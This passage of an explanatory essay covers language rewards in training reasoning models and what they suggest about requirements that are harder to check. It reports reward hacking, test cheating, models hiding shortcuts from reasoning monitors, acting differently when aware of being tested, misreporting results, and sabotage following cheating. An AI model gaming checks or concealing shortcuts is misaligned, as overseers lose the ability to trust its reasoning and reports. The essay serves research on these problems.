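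Wang and colleagues therefore check each line of the reasoning separately. They remove the mathematics, identify the language of the remaining text with langdetect, and calculate the share of lines in the target language. A correct response earns 1, plus 0.1 if this share reaches a threshold. The threshold starts at 10% and rises a step each time 90% of the correct responses meet it, until it reaches 95%. Before this training, they fine-tune the model on English reasoning with 30% of the lines translated, so that it already produces some of the target language.

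On a set of mathematics problems in five languages, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with this method gave a correct response with at least 90% of its lines in the right language 32.3% of the time. The paper's version of M-Thinker reached 23.4%, and the simple bonus reached 20.2%. On the 8-billion-parameter model the figures were closer, at 37.1%, 34.0% and 30.2%. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because its reward measures nearly the same thing as the test.

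They also tried rewarding the model directly for the share of lines in the right language, without a rising threshold. The model switched languages faster, but its accuracy was lower at every stage of training. They think it switched before it had learned to reason well in the new language. A finer measure can therefore provide a clearer signal and still make the model switch too soon.

Finer checks can also be gamed in new ways. If the score depends on the share of lines in the right language, a model could put its English reasoning in one very long line and surround it with short Thai ones. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that their model's longest lines were longer than usual in most languages. In French, they averaged 223 tokens, compared with 184 for the model trained with the simple bonus. Langdetect labelled at least 96.7% of these lines as the right language, but this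 is weak evidence on its own because langdetect had also mislabelled the mixed Thai response. An AI judge found mixing in only 0.7% to 1.6% of the longest lines, which is better evidence that the model was not putting English there.

Rewarding the share of words in the target language, as DeepSeek does, avoids the problem of long lines but could encourage padding. A response with 100 words of English reasoning and 300 words of Ukrainian filler is 75% Ukrainian. More filler would raise the score without making the reasoning easier for a Ukrainian reader to follow. Requiring a correct answer as well doesn't prevent this, because the model can still work out the answer in English.

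Checking each character's script would catch even a single Chinese character in a Tibetan headline. But like the script check in FLORES-NO-LATIN, it could penalise legitimate names and would miss a switch between languages that share a script, such as Tibetan and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan.

### Right language, wrong content

Even a perfect language detector would identify only a text's language, so it would give the maximum score to a false statement in good Ukrainian, or to the same Ukrainian sentence repeated fifty times.

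Liu and colleagues observed this kind of repetition when they tested versions of Qwen3-1.7B, trained with different rewards, on problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. The version trained with the 0.1 bonus responded in the right language 100.0% of the time, but 30.7% of its responses got stuck in repetition. Their version of M-Thinker used the right language in 99.8% of responses and got stuck in 44.4%, so measuring language alone would have missed the problem in both models. The version rewarded only for correct answers almost never used the right language, but just 3.8% of its responses were repetitive.

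Liu and colleagues' own method gives repetitive responses no reward, and its repetition rate was 9.8%. But a repetition check is another test of form. The cook could receive a varied, fluent Arabic paragraph about the history of bread, followed by "750 grams". This response would pass the tests for language, repetition and the correct number without explaining the calculation, because none of them checks whether the explanation supports the answer.

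Measures of meaning can help, but they also miss important errors. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a Korean translation of a geometry problem was very close to the original in meaning overall but turned "parallelogram" into "quadrilateral", losing a condition needed to solve it. COMET, a widely used automatic measure of translation quality, gave this translation 0.872 and an accurate one 0.831.

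To train translation, Liu and colleagues reward the model if it can still solve the translated problem. This tests whether the translation preserved the information that mattered, but the model may also fail because the problem is too hard. At first, 31.3% of correct translations received no reward. This fell to 5.2% when they kept only problems that the model could already solve fairly reliably in English. The share of incorrect translations that received a reward also fell, from 5.3% to 2.2%. Some errors remain because a mistranslated problem can still lead to the right number.

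## Whether a model should reason in the user's language

DeepSeek's language term scored only the model's reasoning, Gnani.AI's scored only the answer, and M-Thinker's scored both. The developers evidently disagreed about what users want. Nearly everyone would agree that the cook should get an answer in Arabic, but it is less clear that the reasoning should be in Arabic too. If the model calculates the amount of flour in English and then explains the result in Arabic, the cook may never see the English, so it might do no harm.

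A reward should clearly require the answer to be in the user's language, but it needs to require the same of the reasoning only if someone has to read that reasoning.

Many reasoning models already treat the language of their reasoning differently from the language of their answers. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) gave models logic puzzles in six languages. When the puzzles were in Arabic, a version of Llama trained to imitate R1 mixed Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese in its reasoning, but its final answers stayed closer to the language of the puzzle. The researchers think this is because training usually scores the answer and leaves the reasoning unconstrained. In the Ukrainian experiment, though, Llama's reasoning and answers both switched to English.

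### What forcing a language costs

The main reason to let a model reason in any language is that models often solve more problems when they can. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, on 500 mathematics problems. When the problems were in Chinese, the model switched languages in 77.4% of its responses. When the researchers kept it from producing English tokens, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points.

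Some of the English was probably useful. In a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, the model used the English word "undefined". Li and colleagues point out that the Chinese equivalents are more ambiguous and take two tokens instead of one. In another model, they found that mixed-language responses did better than single-language responses to the same problem, so GRPO reinforced the mixing.

They conclude that mixing languages is a strategy that helps the model reason, but they tested this by blocking words, which is a harsh test. QwQ had learned to reason with some English, so blocking the word it would otherwise have written could disrupt its reasoning, even if a model trained to work in Chinese would have done well. The same restriction improved accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. Wang and colleagues also found large improvements when they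 confined models' reasoning to the Latin alphabet or to Chinese characters. The benefit may come less from mixing languages than from using the language in which the model best handles the problem.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) found larger losses in *When Models Reason in Your Language*. They wrote the first sentence of the model's reasoning in the language they wanted and let the model continue. The table compares this method with simply telling the model which language to reason in. The results are for a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, averaged over 11 languages.

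| Test | Reasoning in the right language, told | Same, first sentence supplied | Accuracy, told | Same, first sentence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| MGSM (grade-school mathematics) | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |

There was no loss on the grade-school problems, but the model was already mostly using the right language, so the supplied sentence changed little.

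*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports very uneven results from the same technique on general-knowledge questions. In Yoruba, it cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 26% to 8%. But a 70-billion-parameter model became more accurate in nine of 15 languages, including Hindi. Its accuracy in Hindi rose from 65% to 75% as the share of its reasoning in Hindi rose from 4% to 73%. Reasoning in the user's language therefore does not always lower accuracy, even without extra training.

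### What changes with training

A model forced to reason in Swahili at test time has had little training in doing so. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) provided such training in *GRPO Beyond English*. They trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, logic and similar puzzles in 11 languages. For each training language, they rewarded one version of a model for reasoning in English and, where possible, another for reasoning in the language of the puzzle.

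A wrong answer earned nothing. A correct answer earned 1 point, plus half a point for the right format and half a point for reasoning in the rewarded language. A correct, well-formatted response therefore earned 2 points if the reasoning was in the rewarded language and 1.5 otherwise. When Swahili was the rewarded language, reasoning in Swahili earned more points on average than reasoning in English as long as its success rate was more than three-quarters of the English rate.

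In the languages used for training, models reasoned in English 90.7% of the time under the English reward and in the puzzle's language 94.9% of the time under the other reward. English reasoning was more accurate, but only by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The gap was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, German, Chinese or Japanese.

These averages leave out some of the hardest cases. Dobler and colleagues could reward reasoning in a language only if the model already used it at least 2.5% of the time, and they compared accuracy only where both rewards had worked. For several models, Chinese was the only language other than English that met the 2.5% threshold. They also ran each experiment with a single random seed.

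A small average gap can hide severe losses. After training on Bengali puzzles with a reward for Bengali reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 did much worse on easy mathematics than before training. When the reward was for English reasoning instead, it improved. The 1-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern in Swahili but not in Bengali, so a developer couldn't have predicted one result from the other.

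Some of the damage came from the language of the training prompts rather than the language of reasoning. Some Qwen3 models trained on Swahili or Telugu puzzles became much worse at unfamiliar tasks with English content, even though the reward favoured English reasoning. Several models also got worse at harder mathematics when none of their training prompts were in English. Developers who saw only the final scores might easily blame the reasoning language instead.

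In *Budget Alignment*, a report on work in progress, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) took a 7-billion-parameter model that imitated R1 and fine-tuned it on 817 examples of reasoning in several languages. They then trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems, with a small bonus for reasoning in the right language. The resulting model beat the original on both accuracy and use of the right language in 9 of 12 combinations of language and test. On competition problems in Japanese, the chance that at least one of ten attempts was correct rose from 22.6% to 34.4%.

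The original model had no comparable extra training in English, so these gains don't show that reasoning in Japanese had caught up with reasoning in English. Under the same approach, the same measure fell from 70.1% to 46.6% on medical questions in French, a drop that Chen and colleagues attribute to a reward that covered only mathematics.

These experiments weaken the claim that reasoning in the user's language inherently reduces accuracy. After training, the gap is small in several languages, and on the Chinese exam questions, reasoning in the user's language was more accurate. The larger losses in earlier work probably came partly from a lack of training to reason in those languages, though the models and tests differ too much for an exact comparison. The remaining gap could still come from pretraining, since it is widest in languages with less text online. Pretraining or an inherent disadvantage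 could equally explain the slight loss in programming that DeepSeek saw with its language term. A fairer test would compare two languages that appeared equally often in a model's pretraining data.

### Who needs to read the reasoning

The opposing case is that people, starting with the user, need to be able to read the reasoning. Qi and colleagues argue that users can check a model's reasoning only if it is in a language they know. *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning across cultures, makes the same argument, even though forcing an untrained 4-billion-parameter model to reason in the user's language lowered its performance by 2.17 points on average.

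How much users gain from reasoning in their language depends on the question. The cook could check "500 ÷ 4 × 6 = 750" in any language, but someone asking whether two medicines are safe together would need to understand the words. A developer could translate the English reasoning for that person, but the translation might add mistakes like the one that changed "parallelogram" to "quadrilateral".

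Overseers have a different reason to want readable reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading AI companies and institutes, argues that such reasoning offers a way to catch misbehaviour before it does harm. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token, so on a hard enough task it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. An automated monitor can read them too. Models that cheat on a task have sometimes written "Let's hack" in their reasoning first.

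This argument supports readable reasoning, not necessarily in the user's language. An English-speaking overseer can read reasoning in English but the cook can't, and the reverse may be true of reasoning in Swahili. A monitor that is a language model may be able to read both, or a mixture that a human couldn't follow.

Monitoring can fail even when the reasoning is readable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that the reasoning may omit information the monitor needs, or the monitor may misjudge information that is there. Zhao and colleagues cut reasoning short and inserted errors to see whether the final answers changed. They found that models depended more on their written reasoning in other languages than in English, and that larger models depended on it less. Reasoning in the user's language might therefore be a better guide than English reasoning to how the model reached its answer,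 even when the answer is less accurate.

Rewarding a model for reasoning in the user's language could also undermine the monitoring that the reward is meant to help. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding reasoning for its style or content may make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. A language check is a mild case, because it gives a model no direct reason to hide a plan to cheat. But M-Thinker's Thai reasoning passed such a check while much of the work was in English and Chinese. Korbak and colleagues also decline to recommend showing reasoning to users. Showing it would help users follow the working and report problems, but it could also push developers to train the reasoning to look safe, making it less useful to the overseer.

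Where preferences differ, developers could let users choose the language, but training can make a model ignore that choice. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that a Qwen model they had taught to reason in Greek ignored an explicit instruction to switch language in all 1,000 tests. A different model trained with the same recipe still followed the instruction 95% of the time. Retraining on matched examples in both languages partly restored the ability to switch while keeping the question's language as the default.

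### Does reinforcement learning make reasoning unreadable?

When a model's reasoning switches from Arabic to English, some people can still read it. Researchers have argued in online forums over whether reinforcement learning naturally leads to reasoning that nobody can read, which would be more worrying.

People who expect a model's reasoning to drift point first to incentives. Developers used to train models mostly on text that people had written or judged, whereas rewarding models only for correct answers permits unlimited drift, as Sullivan and Koller proved. The best direct evidence for this view is OpenAI's 2026 report that its o3 model, during reinforcement learning, increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever might be overseeing or grading it. This happened before any safety training, so safety training can't have caused it.

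Some reasoning is much stranger than that. A published sample from GPT-5 includes the complete sentence "Ear illusions." According to Sullivan and Koller, a 2025 study by Jose found apparently nonsensical passages in the reasoning of several leading models, and removing them considerably lowered performance. This suggests the passages were useful. It is weaker evidence of a private language, because performance could also drop when a model has to continue from text unlike what it produced in training.

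The sceptics reply that o3 and related models are unusual, and that most other companies' models, including some more capable than o3, write reasoning that people can follow. They also question whether odd-looking shorthand is more efficient. In one logic problem, DeepSeek-V3.2 shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", but each abbreviation takes two tokens where the full word takes one. Pressure to save tokens would not explain these abbreviations, but people write this way in hasty notes, which would have been in the model's pretraining data.

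On this view, readability depends largely on where reinforcement learning starts. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) supports part of the argument. Supervised training on a small set of good reasoning examples made it easier for a separate checker to reach the same answer from the model's reasoning, and reinforcement learning then made it easier still. The Greek model also kept its reasoning language without a reward for doing so, although its training run was short.

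The other side objects that companies rarely disclose everything they do to a model's reasoning, so readable text may result from training that outsiders don't know about. Sceptics pointed to Anthropic's Claude models, which stayed readable after the company said it had stopped rewarding their reasoning directly. It then emerged that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some training episodes, and nobody in the debate could show how much difference this made. The sceptics also fairly complained that no readable model could count against the theory if hidden training can explain them all.

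There is good evidence that reinforcement learning can change what words mean in a model's reasoning, but not that it must make the reasoning unreadable. To test whether unreadable reasoning comes from the training itself or from unclear reasoning at the start, a developer could start several copies of one model from reasoning of differing clarity, train them all with the same reward for correct answers, and hide the reasoning from every grader. If the copies that started with clear reasoning also became unreadable, then a clear start would not be enough to keep reasoning readable.

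## What the case suggests about wanted behaviours that are harder to check

When a model answers in the wrong language, a developer can count the errors with free software and add a term to the reward. Users also want natural prose, honest expressions of doubt and a warning when the model has taken a shortcut, all of which are harder to check. If the objective leaves them out, these behaviours might disappear, as Llama's Ukrainian did.

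### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied an idealised version of this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and the person's utility $U$ rises whenever any of them rises. A machine changes the world step by step to increase an objective that covers only $J$ of these attributes, with $J < L$. The attributes compete for resources, so they are subject to a constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $s$ lists the values of all the attributes and $C$ increases with each one. Once $C(s)$ reaches 0, the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

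Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective because the other two are harder to measure. If the system starts with high diversity and well-being, it might move through these states:

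| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The incomplete objective helps at first because revenue and engagement start so low. After the second row, the system gives up 8 points of diversity and well-being to gain 4 points on its objective. In the last step it gives up 2 points to gain 0.14, and utility ends below its starting value.

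The first theorem is that if the optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, so the optimisation would not have settled.

The second theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the example above, the loss stops once diversity and well-being reach zero, because resource use depends on their squares, so negative values would use up resources again.

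Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell connect their model to "negative side effects", a problem that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described in 2016. The problem arises when designers leave a feature out of the objective because it seems irrelevant, and it later turns out to matter. Because the objective gives that feature no weight, a machine that follows the objective will give up any amount of it for the slightest gain in the features that are included.

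### How well the theorem fits language

In Llama's Ukrainian run, the omitted attribute fell almost to its lowest possible value, much as the first theorem predicts. The second theorem fits less well because an answer can't be less than 0% Ukrainian. A reply entirely in English may be useless to the reader, but the loss can't grow any larger than that.

The assumption about competing resources often fails. Llama got better at Thai problems while still writing mostly in Thai, and the Greek model kept reasoning in the same language. The theorem also assumes that the machine optimises as far as it can, but developers stop training much earlier, after 40 steps in the case of Gnani.AI's first run.

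Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant while the machine works, much as the Ukrainian experiment did by discarding responses that were mostly in English. The other is to let people revise the objective as they see the results, as DeepSeek did when it added a language term for R1. Both remedies were straightforward in these cases because the developers knew which attribute they were losing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is much harder. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places their paper among proposals to limit how strongly a system optimises a flawed objective. Limiting optimisation in this way would not require a complete list of attributes.

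### Traits that accompany success

An omitted behaviour can also change without competing for anything, simply because it tends to appear in successful answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads under natural selection. Let $s$ measure how strongly a response shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the trait is visible in the text, its average level changes by

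$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

The trait becomes more common if the responses that training makes more likely tend to have it, whether or not it helped them succeed. The two-choice model of Ukrainian and English is a special case. If an update raises each response's probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, the covariance is proportional to $q(1-q)$ times the accuracy gap. The same product separated the runs that switched to English from those that did not.

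To test the equation on a language model, Soubki and colleagues trained a small version of Qwen on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint that another person had suggested a certain answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The model ended up following almost every wrong hint in one of three runs where hints were right 50% of the time, and in two of three at both 75% and 90%. Models trained with less reliable hints, or with none, did not learn to follow them. The equation's estimate of the change was within 0.016 of the measured value in every condition.

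The models apparently adopted a shortcut that worked often enough. This was not quite an omitted requirement, because following a wrong hint earned nothing. It was also a case of underspecification, since runs with the same reward and the same kind of hints ended differently.

The equation accounts for a change between two saved versions of a model but does not predict the next change. It still gives developers a quantity to measure during training, as Raj and colleagues did when they compared rewards for Latin-script and Indic-script answers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

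### Three harder behaviours

The theorem and the Price equation both suggest that leaving a requirement out of the objective puts it at risk but doesn't make its loss certain. Developers also need to be able to notice and correct a loss, and the table compares how well they can do this for answer language and for the three harder behaviours.

| Wanted behaviour | Do people agree on it? | Is there an independent check? | Do users notice failure? | Can a model game the check? |
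|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer language | Nearly always | Yes, cheap software | Usually at once | Yes, with mixed text |
| Fluency | Mostly | Native speakers, or a model trained to imitate them | Often, if they are native speakers | Probably |
| Confidence that matches accuracy | Broadly | Yes, over many questions with known answers | Rarely from one answer | Less easily, if the scoring rule is sound |
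| Openness about shortcuts | Broadly | Only if someone finds the shortcut separately | Rarely | Yes, by not mentioning the shortcut |

### Fluency

A reply can be entirely in Norwegian and still sound like translated English. A language detector would give it a perfect score, but a Norwegian reader might find it awkward. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can stay fluent when its reward doesn't measure fluency.

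The researchers, at the University of Oslo, took a model pretrained on a lot of Norwegian text and fine-tuned it briefly on 1,000 English conversations. The model then wrote eight answers to each Norwegian prompt, and an AI judge scored them on qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on answers machine-translated from English into Norwegian.

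Five native speakers compared the results only for fluency. They preferred the model trained with the judge to the one trained on translations in 67.5% of comparisons, counting a tie as half. They also preferred it to the judge itself, Mistral Nemo, in 91.8%.

The team repeated the training with eight different judges and measured fluency automatically. The judges' own Norwegian scored between 39.0% and 84.2%, but the models trained with them all scored between 92.1% and 94.2%, and the two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated. This shows that a model can still meet a requirement after reinforcement learning even if the training objective omits it. It does not show how well the judges can recognise fluent Norwegian, since a model that writes the language poorly may still judge it well.

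Samuel and colleagues suggest that fluency survived because the model learned only from its own answers, which pretraining had already made fluent. The Price equation supports this explanation. If nearly all the answers are fluent, fluency hardly varies, so it can't covary much with anything. The training also penalised the model for moving away from the starting model, which may have helped preserve fluency.

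Supervised fine-tuning did more damage here than reinforcement learning, the reverse of what happened to Qwen's Korean. A model that learns to imitate translated answers also learns their awkward phrasing, and the model trained this way scored only 85.7% for fluency. Even using translations for just the 1,000 training examples that came before reinforcement learning lowered the final score from 94.2% to 91.0%.

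The initial English fine-tuning had made the model more likely to answer Norwegian prompts in English. When Mistral Large was the judge, the model learned to answer consistently in Norwegian within about 50 steps. This judge's scores evidently favoured Norwegian answers, though other AI judges' scores may not.

Fluency is harder to define than the language of an answer. Individual annotators agreed with the group's preference in 83.2% of comparisons that were not ties. The automatic scorer, trained on learners' mistakes and on text translated into English and back, agreed with the annotators in 85.5% of clear cases. That is good enough to compare models, but the researchers did not use the scorer as a reward. A model trained against it might learn to write a narrow kind of sentence that scores well but that readers find dull.

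### Confidence that matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports being 80% sure. A program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to "certainly 750" and "perhaps 750", so calibration, like answer language, is a requirement that the reward omits. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this reward encourages guessing. A guess with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.3, while "I don't know" gets 0.

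*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured how training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems affected its calibration. The model became more accurate but also more confident, including when it was wrong. Its overconfidence score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 0.312 to 0.362, though the exact size of the change is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems. This may have happened because confident answers are more often correct, so training could reinforce a confident manner along with correctness, and the model could then use that manner in all its answers.

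Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also found that ordinary reinforcement learning worsens calibration. Their remedy is to have the model state its confidence $q$ as a number between 0 and 1 and to include a Brier score in the reward, which penalises the squared distance between $q$ and the outcome:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \big(q - \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\big)^2.$$

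Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right. The average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2,$$

which is highest when $q = p$. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, it averages −0.27 when it claims to be 90% sure and 0.09 when it admits to 30%. With honest confidence the average comes to $p^2$, so the model still earns more by finding a better answer.

Damani and colleagues prove their result for penalties that have a limit. Suppose a developer instead used the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, which has no lower limit. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would then score about −0.31 on average. The model could score 0, which is better, by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. The Brier score removes this incentive because that answer still scores 0, while an honest attempt scores more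 on average.

In their experiments, adding the Brier score improved calibration. The later study of Qwen3-8B found that existing methods for improving calibration reduced accuracy. Researchers similarly disagree about whether a language term has to reduce accuracy, and in both cases the answer probably depends on the model and the method.

Calibration is easier to score than fluency but harder for a user to judge. A developer with a set of known answers can calculate it exactly, and false confidence will not raise the average reward. But a user can learn very little about calibration from a single answer. If a model gives an answer with 90% confidence and is wrong, this could be one of the 10% of cases where a well-calibrated model would be wrong.

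The score also has limits. It rewards confidence that matches the grader's verdicts, so if the grader wrongly accepts some answers, the model learns to be confident in those too. It covers only the number the model reports, so a model could report 30% and then explain its answer in a tone that expresses no doubt. Good calibration on mathematics may not carry over to medical questions, just as M-Thinker's use of the right language did not carry over to Arabic.

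### Openness about shortcuts

A model asked to write a program that passes a set of tests might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected results without solving the problem. Developers don't want it to do this, but if it does, they want it to mention the shortcut so that someone can catch it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose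 from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% is the fall in incriminating words, not in the number of shortcuts the model admitted. If there were 100 shortcuts at the start and their number rose by 26%, as suspicious features did, the model would have admitted about 89 at the start and 80 of 126 at the end, a fall of only 10%. The number it took silently would have risen from about 11 to 46. On these assumptions, incriminating words declined much faster than admissions, perhaps because the model discussed each shortcut more briefly.

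Such a penalty can backfire by giving the highest reward to shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 60% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and passing earns a reward of 1, reduced by 0.5 if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt then earns 0.6 on average, which is more than the 0.5 for a shortcut the reasoning mentions but less than the 1 for a shortcut it leaves out.

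A language term has less of this problem because the detector measures what the user wants, such as whether an answer is in Arabic, even if mixed text can fool it. A mention of a shortcut is only evidence that the model took one, and removing the mention leaves the shortcut in place. To reward openness properly, a developer has to find the shortcuts some other way, such as by inspecting the code, and then check whether the model disclosed them. A developer who can find the shortcuts could penalise them directly.

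This was a small run, separate from the training of any model that Google released. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. The comparison is fairly good evidence that the misplaced penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, though more runs would strengthen it. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

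Models can also leave shortcuts unmentioned for other reasons. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Black and colleagues (2026) trained open models on programming tasks where cheating was possible. When the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the original model, the models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning read as though they were solving the problem, plausibly because honest-looking reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written. This kind of penalty may have helped protect fluency in Norwegian, but here it seems to have preserved only the appearance of honest work.

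### Reasons not to generalise

One objection to drawing lessons from wrong-language answers is that they are easy to see and developers soon fix them. Meta almost eliminated Llama's English replies to Arabic prompts within two generations. A fault that users can't see might last much longer, so the language case is weak evidence of how long such faults last.

This is largely right, but developers did not always fix the problem just because it was visible. Gnani.AI, for example, released a model that often replied in English to questions in Indic languages. Users may notice a fault long before developers measure it or decide that the reward should account for it.

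Behaviours that are harder to check can improve too. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But the improvement is hard to measure. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in settings designed to tempt a model to cheat. It cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model. In one of these settings, adding a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1.

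Fable 5.2 had also misreported the numbers in its own code, so some of the solutions that looked honest were not. The author did this work in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a low rate of cheating in a test may be partly due to the model's awareness of being tested. A developer can avoid this problem when counting wrong-language answers by running a language detector over ordinary conversations.

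Another objection is that wrong-language answers don't seem to lead to anything worse. Qwen's switch to English spread from mathematics to general knowledge, but it was still the same fault. None of the language experiments tested whether a model that had switched languages also became more likely to deceive or cause harm.

The evidence is mixed on whether learning to cheat with shortcuts makes a model misbehave more widely. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* compares several studies of this question. In a 2025 study, Anthropic trained a model in its own programming environments and found that cheating was followed by sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, consistently across its tests. Black and colleagues tried to reproduce this with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models reliably learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some tests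 and some runs. The language case can't explain this difference, and it gives no reason to expect that every omitted requirement will lead to wider misbehaviour.

The most serious objection is that wrong-language answers involve no concealment. An Arabic speaker who gets an English reply notices the error immediately, and the model gains nothing by hiding it. M-Thinker's mixed text got past a language detector, but a Thai reader would have noticed the mixing.

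However, the same kind of training can make a model more likely to take a shortcut without disclosing it. As with Llama's English, the behaviour becomes more likely because it earns more reward, without any plan to deceive. The two cases differ in what is penalised. If admitting a fault lowers the reward and the fault itself does not, training favours models that don't admit faults, and a larger penalty of the same kind makes the problem worse. For language, a larger penalty for English gave Zhang and colleagues a model that reliably wrote in the languages they had trained it on.
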